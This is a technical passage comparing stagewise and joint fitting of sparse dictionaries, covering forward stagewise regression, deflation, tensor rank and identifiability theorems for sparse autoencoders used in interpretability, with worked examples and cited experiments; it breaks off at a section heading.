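Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*, showed that, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, forward stagewise regression becomes a lasso whose coefficients may not turn back. The two paths coincide whenever the lasso's coefficients never turn back anyway. This happens for every possible $y$ exactly when

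$$(X_A^\top X_A)^{-1}\mathbf{1} \ge 0$$

for every subset $A$ of the predictors and every way of flipping their signs. Predictors at right angles to each other satisfy the condition. Step functions that jump at different points also satisfy it, although they are correlated.

Three predictors are enough to break it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be at right angles, and let $x_3$ have cosine $\rho$ with each of them. The entry for $x_3$ is then

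$$\frac{1-2\rho}{1-2\rho^2},$$

which is negative once $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. An atom less than 60° from each of two orthogonal atoms can therefore make the paths part. For some inputs, both methods give $x_3$ weight early on, because it resembles both of the others. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ become active, the lasso moves weight away from $x_3$, but forward stagewise regression leaves it there.

Fitting methods that produce different coefficients can still predict about equally well. Hastie and colleagues compared the lasso with forward stagewise fitting on simulated data with 60 observations and 1,000 predictors. The predictors were in groups of 20 with correlations of 0.95, and one predictor in each group affected the outcome. The two methods' coefficient paths agreed only in the early stages. Later, the lasso's coefficients fluctuated widely while the forward stagewise coefficients never reversed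 direction, yet both methods reached about the same minimum test error. Forward stagewise fitting took longer to overfit, so Hastie and colleagues suggest it may be the better choice when there are many correlated predictors.

When there are more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The lasso path ends at the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. The forward stagewise path also ends at a single solution, but Hastie and colleagues could not say what distinguishes it. Reconstructing one activation from an SAE's dictionary is a problem of this kind, because the dictionary has more atoms than the activation has entries.

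### What step size and refitting change

The size of the steps can decide which components a sequential method uses. In the previous section, matching pursuit described the input (1, 0.9) with 1.34 of the diagonal, 0.05 of (1, 0) and −0.05 of (0, 1). It took full steps, each removing as much error as one atom can. With tiny steps, the diagonal's coefficient rises only to 1.17 before (1, 0) becomes equally correlated with the residual. Both coefficients then rise by 0.10, to 1.27 for the diagonal and 0.10 for (1, 0). Basis pursuit finds the same description, which has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

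Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2015), in *A New Perspective on Boosting in Linear Regression via Subgradient Optimization*, analysed a version that moves by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the full step. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, including 1, each step multiplies the gap between the current squared error and the least possible error by at most

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)}{4\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p}{s_{\min}},$$

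where $p$ is the number of predictors and $s_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. On a leukemia dataset with $\kappa \approx 270$, the guarantee requires about 2,500 full steps to cut the gap to a tenth, or about 13,000 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The slow greedy rates in the previous section hold for all dictionaries at once, whereas $\gamma$ depends on the particular dictionary and can be very close to 1.

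By the same theorem, the predictions converge to the unique least-squares predictions. The coefficients approach a least-squares solution, but there are infinitely many such solutions if the predictors are linearly dependent. In the (1, 0.9) example, full steps and tiny steps both reach zero error but end at different solutions.

Refitting can correct some of this. Forward stepwise regression refits all the coefficients after adding each predictor, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but it never reconsiders its choice of predictors. Efron and colleagues warn that it can be too greedy, because a useful predictor correlated with the first choice may never enter the model. In 100 simulated datasets with 64 predictors, forward stepwise regression captured at most 95.0% of the true signal on average, then got worse quickly as it added more predictors. The lasso, forward stagewise regression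 and least angle regression all peaked at about 96.3% and declined slowly.

Freund and colleagues modified the sequential method so that, after many small steps, its result is close to the joint lasso solution. Before each step, their algorithm multiplies every coefficient by $1 - \varepsilon/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the limit on the absolute sum of the coefficients. Weight from early steps therefore decays unless later steps renew it. Least-squares refitting does not push the absolute sum down in this way, because it minimizes only error.

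### Where sequence is harmless, and where it is not

In principal component analysis, sequence makes no difference. The method looks for the directions in which the data have the largest average squared length. Let $M$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the data, with eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $s_i$:

$$M = s_1 v_1v_1^\top + s_2 v_2v_2^\top + \dots$$

The first stage finds $v_1$. Subtracting each input's component along $v_1$ removes the first term and leaves the others unchanged, so the second stage finds $v_2$, the same vector we would get by computing all the eigenvectors together. Statisticians call this subtraction deflation. Horobeţ and Turatti (2023) note in *When does subtracting a rank-one approximation decrease tensor rank?* that subtracting any critical rank-one approximation from a matrix lowers its rank, even if that approximation isn't the best one.

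In a linear autoencoder, imposing an order on the atoms can identify individual components that joint training alone cannot. Wang and colleagues point out that training on squared error finds only the subspace that the leading components span, because remixing the atoms does not change the reconstruction. If the loss also includes the reconstruction error from the first atom alone, the first two, and so on, and the atoms are kept orthogonal, training recovers the individual components in order.

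The argument fails when the components are not eigenvectors, as with sparse principal components, each of which may use only a few of the measurements. Suppose four measurements have variance 1, with correlations of 0.5 between the first and second, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0.5 between the third and fourth. The other pairs are uncorrelated, and each component may use two measurements. The best single component combines the second and third and captures a variance of 1.6. But the first and fourth measurements are each correlated only with a measurement already used, and adding the best remaining component raises the total to only about 2.76. If we choose both components together, we can pair the first measurement with the second and the third with the fourth, which captures 3.0.

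With tensors, subtracting the best component can make the remaining problem harder than the original one. A third-order tensor is an array with three indices. It has rank one if its entries are products $a_i b_j c_k$, written $a \otimes b \otimes c$, and its rank is the smallest number of such terms that add up to it. Let $a$ and $b$ be unit vectors 60° apart, and let $T = a \otimes a \otimes a + b \otimes b \otimes b$, which has rank 2. If $e_1$ points halfway between $a$ and $b$ and $e_2$ is at right angles to it, the best rank-one approximation is $1.30\, e_1 \otimes e_1 \otimes e_1$. Subtracting it leaves

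$$0.43\,(e_1 \otimes e_2 \otimes e_2 + e_2 \otimes e_1 \otimes e_2 + e_2 \otimes e_2 \otimes e_1),$$

which has rank 3. The greedy first step has turned a two-term problem into one that needs four terms in total.

In *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*, Stegeman and Comon (2009) proved that this is the normal case for real 2×2×2 tensors. A typical tensor of this size has rank 2 or 3, and subtracting its best rank-one approximation leaves a tensor of rank 3 in both cases. They also note that tensor decompositions, unlike most matrix decompositions, are unique under mild conditions. In the example, $a$ and $b$ are therefore the only correct answer, and the sequential method finds neither.

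Deflation works if the terms are orthogonal, because the best approximation is then one of the terms. Horobeţ and Turatti studied the set of all tensors that repeated subtraction can reduce to zero. They found that in some cases this set contains only tensors built from orthogonal terms and limits of such tensors, while in others it is somewhat larger. An SAE dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so researchers can't expect its atoms to be orthogonal.

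### Two features that sometimes occur together

A small dictionary-learning problem has the same difficulty. Suppose each input is $e_1 = (1, 0)$ with probability 0.4, $e_2 = (0, 1)$ with probability 0.4, or $e_1 + e_2$ with probability 0.2. The two true features are $e_1$ and $e_2$. Atoms have length one, feature activities cannot be negative, and there are no bias terms. We assume the encoder always finds the best activities for the current atoms, so any difference between the results comes from how we fit the atoms.

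We start with stagewise fitting, one atom per stage and no sparsity penalty. An atom at angle $\theta$ from $e_1$, anywhere between the two axes, removes on average

$$0.4\cos^2\theta + 0.4\sin^2\theta + 0.2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 0.6 + 0.2\sin 2\theta$$

of the inputs' squared length, which averages 1.2. This is 0.6 for either axis and 0.8 for the diagonal at 45°, so the first atom is $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$. The single inputs make up 80% of the data, but the diagonal captures half of the squared length of each and all of the combined input.

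Stage two is fitted only to the residuals, which are zero for the combined input, (0.5, −0.5) for $e_1$ and (−0.5, 0.5) for $e_2$. The best atom for these is $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$ or its opposite, with equal scores. Since activities cannot be negative, one atom can fit only one of the two residuals, and a third stage has to add the atom with the other sign. Over the three stages, the average squared error falls from 1.2 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0, but the dictionary contains neither true feature.

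These directions are the principal components of the uncentered data. The average of $xx^\top$ has 0.6 on its diagonal and 0.2 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.8 for $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and 0.4 for $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. Fitting in stages works well for finding the orthogonal directions that capture the most squared length, but in this example the true features lie along different directions.

Training two atoms jointly gives a different result. The pair $e_1$ and $e_2$ reconstructs all three inputs exactly, as does any wider pair, such as atoms at −10° and 100°, because the inputs are non-negative combinations of the atoms. A small sparsity penalty makes $e_1$ and $e_2$ the best of these pairs, since widening the angle raises the total activity on every input. With a ReLU SAE's penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best pair overall is very close to the axes, with each atom tilted towards the other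 by about $\lambda/4$ radians, or 1.4° for $\lambda = 0.1$.

Stagewise fitting used three atoms, so to compare fairly we train three atoms jointly. With a sparsity penalty, the best choice is $e_1$, $e_2$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$, which gives each input its own atom. No dictionary can do better, because building a vector from unit-length atoms takes total activity at least equal to the vector's length.

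| Dictionary | Active on $e_1$ | Active on $e_2$ | Active on $e_1+e_2$ | Average L0 | Average total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages: $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $\pm(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.41 |
| Two atoms jointly: $e_1$, $e_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Three atoms jointly: $e_1$, $e_2$, $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.08 |

All three dictionaries explain 100% of the variance (treating the slight tilt of the joint pair as zero), so we cannot distinguish them by reconstruction. They differ in sparsity, but choosing the sparsest would not give us just the true features, because that dictionary has an extra atom for the combination. Its $e_1$ atom is also inactive on a third of the inputs that contain $e_1$. Joint training avoids the difference directions that stagewise fitting produces, but it recovers exactly the two true features only if we give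 it the right number of atoms.

### Why refitting for reconstruction does not help

An obvious remedy is to unfreeze the staged atoms and train them together for a while. If the loss contains only reconstruction error, nothing happens. The gradient for atom $d_i$ is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)\,(x - \hat x)\big],$$

and the residual $x - \hat x$ is zero on every input. The staged dictionary is already a perfect solution to the problem that refitting poses.

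Stopping earlier, while there is still error to remove, does not solve the problem. After two stages the atoms are $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and, say, $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$, and only $e_2$ has a residual. The diagonal atom is the only one active on $e_2$, so gradient descent moves only that atom. It rotates until it reaches $e_2$, where the error is zero and training stops. The dictionary now contains one true feature and one difference direction, so $e_1$ has to be written as $e_2$ plus $\sqrt2$ times the difference atom. The average L0 is 1.6, compared with 1.2 for a dictionary of $e_1$ and $e_2$.

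A sparsity penalty during refitting does create a way out. If we rotate $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$ towards $e_1$ by an angle $\delta$, the total activity needed for $e_1$ becomes

$$\frac{\sin(45^\circ - \delta) + \sin 45^\circ}{\cos\delta},$$

which falls steadily from 1.41 at the start to 1 when the atom reaches $e_1$. The opposite atom can rotate to $e_2$ in the same way. With a small penalty, gradient descent can therefore turn the staged dictionary into the best three-atom one without passing over a barrier. This is similar to the correction of Freund and colleagues, in which pressure towards a small absolute sum removes weight that early steps put in the wrong place.

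Whether joint refitting changes the staged dictionary also depends on how the method enforces sparsity. TopK limits each input to $k$ active features instead of adding a sparsity penalty to the loss. With $k = 2$, the staged dictionary reconstructs every input exactly, so its loss is zero and joint refitting leaves it unchanged. With $k = 1$, it can no longer reconstruct $e_1$ or $e_2$ exactly, so there is an error for refitting to reduce.

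### A sparsity penalty in the first stage

We could instead apply the penalty from the beginning, as Gadgil and colleagues do for SAEs that use one, with the same weight at every stage. The penalty again lowers every activity by $\lambda/2$, so the first stage chooses the atom $d$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \langle x, d\rangle - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

Let $c$ be the probability of the combined input, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ each occur alone with probability $(1-c)/2$. Without a penalty, the diagonal is the best direction whenever $c > 0$, and all directions between $e_1$ and $e_2$ tie when $c = 0$.

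The penalty works against the diagonal because the diagonal is active on every input, and its activity on the single inputs is only 0.71 before shrinkage. An atom along one axis does not respond to the other feature, and its activity on its own feature is 1 before shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the diagonal wins only if the combined input makes up more than about 4% of the data. With $\lambda = 0.92$, the threshold is about 20%. Just below these thresholds, the winning atom is tilted away from an axis by about 5° in the first case and 27° in the second.

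In the example, $c$ is 20%, so the diagonal still comes first unless $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.92. A penalty that large would cut every activity by almost half the length of a single feature. A moderate penalty therefore protects the true features in stage one only if they rarely occur together.

The penalty improves the second stage slightly. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first stage underestimates the diagonal's activity by 0.1, so the residual of $e_1$ still contains a little of the diagonal. The second atom therefore points 8° closer to $e_1$ than $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$ does, but reaching $e_1$ would take a turn of 45°. The combined input leaves a residual of length 0.1. The penalty subtracts exactly that much from any activity, so no later stage with the same penalty can recover the residual.

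The order in which the directions appear also depends on the bias. If the SAE can subtract a constant vector before fitting its atom, stage one finds the direction of greatest variation, $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$, or its opposite instead of the diagonal, so the first atom is still neither of the true features.

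## Theory: when there is one correct dictionary to find

Fitting order cannot matter if a single dictionary minimizes the objective and every procedure reaches it. In practice, several dictionaries may share the lowest loss, or training may stop before reaching it. Stagewise fitting can also miss the minimum of the joint objective even if it solves every stage perfectly, because each stage minimizes the error left by a frozen dictionary. This happened in the two-feature example once the loss included a sparsity penalty.

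Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the data determine one dictionary, up to the numbering and scale of its atoms.

### Classical uniqueness theorems

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove the theorem that comes closest to showing that fitting order is irrelevant. Suppose every input is an exact combination of at most $k$ out of $m$ true features, with $k$ smaller than $m$, and the true features satisfy the spark condition for unique $k$-atom descriptions. Given enough varied inputs, any dictionary of $m$ atoms that reconstructs them all exactly, with at most $k$ atoms active at a time, must consist of the true features. This holds however the dictionary was found, even when $m$ exceeds the number of dimensions.

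The case $k = 1$ shows why. If each true feature occurs alone, each must be a multiple of some atom. Two true features cannot share an atom, because they would then be parallel. The $m$ atoms therefore match the $m$ true features one to one. With $k = 2$, the inputs that use a given pair of true features fill a plane, and two atoms in any other exact dictionary must span the same plane. Two planes that share one true feature meet in the line along that feature, which fixes the feature's direction.

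This argument requires inputs from every possible set of active features. With random strengths, $k+1$ inputs per set are enough, which comes to 14,850 inputs for 100 features active in pairs. The total exceeds $10^{171}$ for 4,096 atoms with 80 active, the setting Wang and colleagues used.

The theorem implies that a procedure that misses the true features must use extra atoms, use extra active features or leave some error. Stagewise fitting can easily do the first two, because atoms and active features both add up over the stages, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will find the true features. The theorem doesn't constrain the two-feature example, because allowing two active features out of two is no restriction.

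Far fewer inputs are enough if the dictionary has only as many atoms as dimensions. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that about $n \log n$ noiseless inputs determine such a dictionary in $n$ dimensions with high probability when the features are sparse and independently active. For $n = 768$, that is roughly 5,100 inputs, times an unspecified constant. The proof uses each feature's activity across the whole dataset. A mixture of two features' activities is non-zero on almost every input where either feature is active, so the sparsest activity patterns belong to single features.

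Their algorithm recovers the features one at a time by solving many separate linear programs. Each program is likely to return the activity pattern of one true feature, and the algorithm keeps the $n$ sparsest independent patterns. The order of the programs makes no difference because each works on the original data, not a residual. Learning features one at a time is therefore harmless when the objective at each step has a true feature as its optimum. In the two-feature example, the optima were instead the diagonal and difference directions.

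SAE training is closer to the problem in Gribonval and Schnass (2009), *Dictionary Identification*, which minimizes the sum of absolute activities subject to exact reconstruction. They proved that about $K \log K$ inputs are usually enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum, again for $K$ atoms in $K$ dimensions without noise. The result holds even if some inputs have many active features. With plentiful data, the proof requires that each atom's squared cosines with the other atoms sum to less than $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is active. For a large random basis this sum is about 1, so even random directions narrowly fail the condition, which is sufficient but may not be necessary.

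If the true dictionary is a local minimum, training is guaranteed to recover it only when it starts close enough. For a typical sparse dataset in two dimensions, the only minima Gribonval and Schnass found were the true dictionary and relabelled copies of it, but they did not prove this in general. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the local result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, but a dictionary fitted in stages could still lie near a different minimum.

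### Zero loss without the true features

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed SAEs and related methods with their actual encoders and decoders, leaving out bias terms. They approximate the loss by counting only the inputs on which a single true feature is active. If true feature $i$ has direction $w_i$, the loss for an SAE becomes

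$$\tilde{L} = \sum_i M_i\,\lVert w_i - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}w_i)\rVert^2,$$

where the weight $M_i$ grows with how often the feature occurs alone and how strong it is.

If we fix which atoms each true feature activates, $\sigma$ passes the selected values through unchanged, and the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and vice versa. It is not convex in both together, because the reconstruction depends on their product. For example, with one atom in one dimension, the loss $(1 - ed)^2$ is zero at $e = d = 1$ and at $e = 2, d = 0.5$, but positive halfway between them. Training can also move to a different activation pattern, where the loss has a different shape.

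The approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every $w_i$, which it can do without learning any of them. The staged dictionary from the previous section does this if its ReLU encoder uses the same directions as its atoms.

This failure depends on sparsity being only weakly enforced. The loss used by Tang and colleagues contains only reconstruction error, so any sparsity has to come from $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ allowed only one active atom per input, zero loss would require each $w_i$ to be a multiple of some atom, so the dictionary would have to contain every true feature.

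Training may also stop before the loss reaches zero. In the two-feature example of Tang and colleagues, the true features $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have weight 1, and the SAE has two atoms but can use only one at a time. Atom 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (0.5, 0.5), and atom 2 is dead. Both features activate atom 1 at strength 1, so the SAE rebuilds each as (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, and the total loss is 1.

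No decoder does better with this encoder, because (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the two targets. With this decoder, an activity of $f$ on $e_1$ gives an error of $(1-f/2)^2 + (f/2)^2$, which is smallest at $f = 1$, and the same holds for $e_2$. The dead atom receives no gradient, so training stops, although one atom per feature would give a loss of zero. The dead atom is the obstacle, because a single atom leaves a loss of 1 even if it points exactly along $e_1$.

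Tang and colleagues also state a general theorem that every achievable pattern dividing the true features among the atoms, with some atom responding to several of them, has a stopping point of this kind. This theorem is too strong. If $e_1$ has a weight of 2 and $e_2$ stays at 1, the best decoder for equal activities is (2/3, 1/3), the best activities for that decoder are in the ratio 2 to 1, and each further round of optimization doubles the ratio. Atom 1 therefore turns towards $e_1$, and no mixed stopping point exists. Tang and colleagues miss this because their published proof covers the encoder's gradient only along the encoder's current direction. The dead atom still stays dead, so the loss settles at 1 instead of zero.

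One remedy is resampling, which restarts dead atoms in directions the SAE reconstructs badly. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 atoms on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and reached a lower final loss with resampling than without it. Resampling makes joint training partly sequential, as does the loss term that Gao and colleagues added for dead atoms.

The approximation behind these results also needs extremely sparse data. If each of $n$ true features is active with probability $q$, the approximation error is at most $n^2q^2$ times the largest possible squared error. At $q = 1/n$, the densest case the theorem allows, this bound equals the largest possible squared error, so it is uninformative. Reducing the bound to 1% of that value requires $q = 0.1/n$, an average of one active feature for every ten inputs.

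### Fixing some atoms in advance

To narrow the set of solutions, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, a penalty that pulls a few chosen atoms and their encoder weights towards directions already known to be meaningful. They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on 1% of inputs, so about ten were active at a time, far more than the theory covers. They trained SAEs with 16,000 atoms and counted a true feature as recovered if at least one encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

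Anchoring raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK SAEs and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs recovered none of these features with or without anchoring, although their average best cosine rose from 0.21 to 0.25. The best of 16,000 random directions would typically reach about 0.15. Sparsity mattered more than anchoring. TopK SAEs limited to 32 active features recovered every true feature without anchors, compared with 86.7% at a limit of 128.

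Anchoring resembles stagewise fitting in that both hold some atoms fixed while training the others. But anchoring fixes atoms at true features, whereas stagewise fitting fixes whatever the first stage found. The true features of real models are unknown, so for embeddings of photographs, Tang and colleagues used the average embeddings of labelled classes as anchors instead. Using 30 of these anchors raised recovery of class averages from zero to about 24%.

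### What every optimal dictionary has in common

Even the best dictionary for an objective may omit the true features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimum must satisfy under a reconstruction loss with a penalty on total activity. The analysis assumes that the encoder always finds the best activities, but assumes nothing about how the data arose.

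One condition relates the angle between two atoms to how their features fire. Let feature 2 have activity $z_2$ with mean $\bar z_2$, and suppose it is off on some inputs. If the atoms are at an angle $\theta$, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of

$$\frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

over the inputs where feature 1 is off. If feature 2 is sometimes off and sometimes at least twice its mean on those inputs, the range includes everything from −1 to 1, and any angle is acceptable.

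Hierarchical features fail this test. If a "labrador" feature fires only when a "dog" feature does, the range shrinks to the single value −1, so the two atoms would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains both features in their natural form.

We can see why by comparing the total activity under two choices of atoms. Suppose "dog" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "labrador" adds (0, 1), so a labrador is (1, 1). Rebuilding a labrador takes a total activity of 2 with the true features as atoms, but only 1.41 with an atom at (1, 1)/√2, and the "dog" feature then no longer fires on labradors. This is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. If every breed gets its own atom in this way, the general feature disappears, which is called feature splitting.

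A related condition limits what an optimal dictionary can leave in the residual. A concept missing from the dictionary can stay there if it varies enough while each existing feature is off. A concept that appears only with "dog" cannot stay in the residual, so the "dog" atom has to tilt towards it.

Stagewise fitting and joint training therefore produce different wrong answers. Suppose a fifth of dogs are labradors, and the true features "dog" and "labrador" are at 0° and 90°. If stage one fits a single atom without a penalty or bias, that atom is at 13°, tilted from "dog" towards "labrador". The next atom is at right angles to it, at 103°, and represents "labrador" minus a little "dog". Joint training of two atoms with a small penalty places them at about 0° and 45°.

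Dorrell also gives a test for when adding atoms would not help. For the loss defined earlier, with penalty weight $\lambda$, a locally optimal dictionary is the global optimum if no residual is longer than $\lambda/2$. A second stage with the same penalty would then learn nothing. But passing the test may require a separate atom for every direction in which data points lie from the bias. In the two-feature example, the dictionary would need a third atom for the combined input. Such a dictionary lists the inputs and need not contain reusable features.

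These conditions hold in at least one trained SAE. Dorrell checked about 14 million feature pairs from an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations, but violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code. The absence of a hierarchy among SAE features is weak evidence about the network, since the loss would remove a strict hierarchy anyway.

### SAEs designed to be identifiable

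Some researchers have changed the SAE so that separate runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same atoms and the same activities. They require both because runs with the same atoms can still give different activities. As the three-atom example showed, a single dictionary can rebuild the same input in several ways.

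Their main theorem guarantees near-identifiability under four conditions:

- The SAE reconstructs almost every input with little error.
- Atoms that are active on either of two typical inputs are close to orthogonal as a group.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so that two inputs can have any one feature in common and no others.
- The strengths of active features vary freely.

While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on strengths was too weak and replaced it. The condition on combinations excludes strict hierarchies, because any two examples that share "labrador" also share "dog".

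The new design makes three changes to a TopK SAE. It allows negative activities, penalizes overlap between atoms likely to be active together, and computes activities in five steps instead of one. Nelson and colleagues tested the changes by adding them one at a time, on artificial data and on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They measured the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs and the overlap in active features, which is the share of features active in either run that were active in both.

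| SAE | Cosine, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Cosine, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activities | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full design was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data, but on Pythia it was the least reproducible of the four, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training that fails to reach the best solution. The artificial features also took both positive and negative values, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage.

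### A testable definition of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that every representation in the network is an exact, non-negative combination of at most $K$ of $M$ fixed directions, and that no combination of up to $2K$ of them comes close to cancelling out. The paper calls the corresponding features atomic.

They prove that this description is unique in a strong sense if every set of $K$ atomic features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. No other exact dictionary with equally well-separated atoms can use fewer active features per input, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least $2K$. This extends Hillar and Sommer's theorem to competing dictionaries of different sizes.

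A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. It assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. If a dictionary of $m$ atoms has the right limit on active features, well-separated atoms and an error within a constant factor of the best for its size, it must recover every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common. The theorem doesn't depend on the fitting procedure, so a staged dictionary that met these conditions would share its most common features with a jointly trained one.

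If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers only about $\sqrt m$ features up to a constant, or about 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. Peng and colleagues observed much more agreement than this when they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models. In the 4,096-atom SAEs, 73% of atoms for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE at a cosine of 0.7 or above. This fits the prediction that common features persist, but the theorem accounts for only a small part of the agreement.

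Peng and colleagues also predict that sufficiently large dictionaries contain both general and specific features, which seems to contradict Dorrell. The two analyses use different objectives. Dorrell's penalty grows with total activity, so moving the "labrador" atom to (1, 1)/√2 lowers the penalty on every labrador. Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active features, and the true pair satisfies any limit of two or more. They also assume that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. An input of (1, 2) would need −1 of "dog" in the absorbed dictionary, but activities can't be negative.

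In one set of experiments, a feature for words beginning with "a" weakened in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest ones. The dip vanished when the smaller SAEs could have as many active features as the largest. Some feature splitting may therefore come from too tight a limit on the number of active features.

### Which assumptions suit language models

Language models easily supply enough data for the theorems that need about $n \log n$ inputs, and Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. But those theorems mostly cover dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, and no dataset could meet the combinatorial requirement for larger dictionaries. It is reasonable to assume moderate sparsity, but not an average of one active feature per ten inputs, because a single token of text has many properties at once.

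Exact reconstruction is unrealistic. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia left about 15% to 18% of the activations' squared length unexplained. Their theorem allows some error, but it guarantees only that differences between runs vanish as the error goes to zero. Some of the error may also be structure that no sum of single directions can capture. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some features of language models are not one-dimensional.

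The assumption that features combine freely is probably the least plausible. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific features in a single SAE with 131,072 atoms. They prove a version of their recovery theorem for simple hierarchies, in which each general feature has two specific ones and only one of these is active at a time. This version determines when each feature fires but only partly determines the directions of the specific features, so two correct dictionaries might not match when compared by cosine similarity.

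The right limit on the number of active features is also unknown for a real model, although simulations by Peng and colleagues suggest that a moderate error does little harm. None of these theorems about SAEs proves that gradient descent reaches a good enough dictionary. Fitting procedures are therefore most likely to agree on common features that often occur without related features. The recovery theorem gives no guarantee for rare features, which make up most of the additional atoms in a large dictionary.

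## Tests on artificial data where the true features are known

Theory doesn't determine which dictionary training will reach, but researchers can test this on artificial data. They choose a set of true features and how often each is active, add up the active ones to make artificial activations, and fit a dictionary to the result. Because they know the true features, they can measure recovery (how many true features have a matching atom) as well as agreement between two dictionaries.

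Two runs can agree perfectly and still fail to recover a true feature, for example when both replace "labrador" with an atom for "dog" and "labrador" together. Atoms from two runs can also both be fairly close to the same true feature but too far apart to match each other.

Tests on artificial data cannot show whether real activations resemble the artificial ones. The tests in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) use 3,072 to 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, which are active independently and with equal probability. Real features probably differ in frequency and depend on each other. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore built a benchmark of 16,384 true features with unequal frequencies, correlations, and trees of general and specific features. They call it a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails on data made from sparse directions is very unlikely to work on a real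 model. Success is weaker evidence, because a real model may contain structure that the generator leaves out.

### The best dictionary for two nested features

The simplest hard case is a nested pair, in which a child feature is never active without its parent. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) poses the open problem of when every optimal dictionary recovers the true directions and when it merges features that occur together. Plascencia reports that Levine's research agenda already includes a proof for two features, in which the optimal dictionary merges them by placing one atom on the parent and the other on the sum of parent and child.

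A short argument shows why when both features always have strength 1. Let the parent be $v_1$ and the child $v_2$, so every non-zero input is either $v_1$ or $v_1+v_2$. For an input $y$, the objective is the smallest value of

$$\tfrac12\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

over all non-negative activities $c_i$, where $\hat y$ is the reconstruction. Let $r$ be the length of $y$ and $s$ the length of $\hat y$. The error is at least $|r-s|$, and the total activity is at least $s$ because atoms have length one. The objective is therefore at least

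$$\tfrac12(r-s)^2 + \lambda s \;\ge\; \lambda r - \tfrac12\lambda^2$$

whenever $\lambda$ is smaller than $r$. An input reaches this minimum only if some atom points exactly along it. With two atoms and two input directions, the only optimum has one atom along $v_1$ and the other along $v_1+v_2$, however rare the child is.

Small trained SAEs find this solution. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes SAEs trained on one nested pair. With one atom, the SAE's atom mostly represents the parent but contains a little of the child. With two atoms, the first points exactly along the parent but stops firing when the child is active, and the second points along a mixture of parent and child.

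Adding the second atom therefore changes the first. Stagewise fitting would keep the first atom tilted, so the two procedures should give different dictionaries even for this pair, though neither dictionary would contain the child's true direction.

### Plascencia's experiment with 256 features

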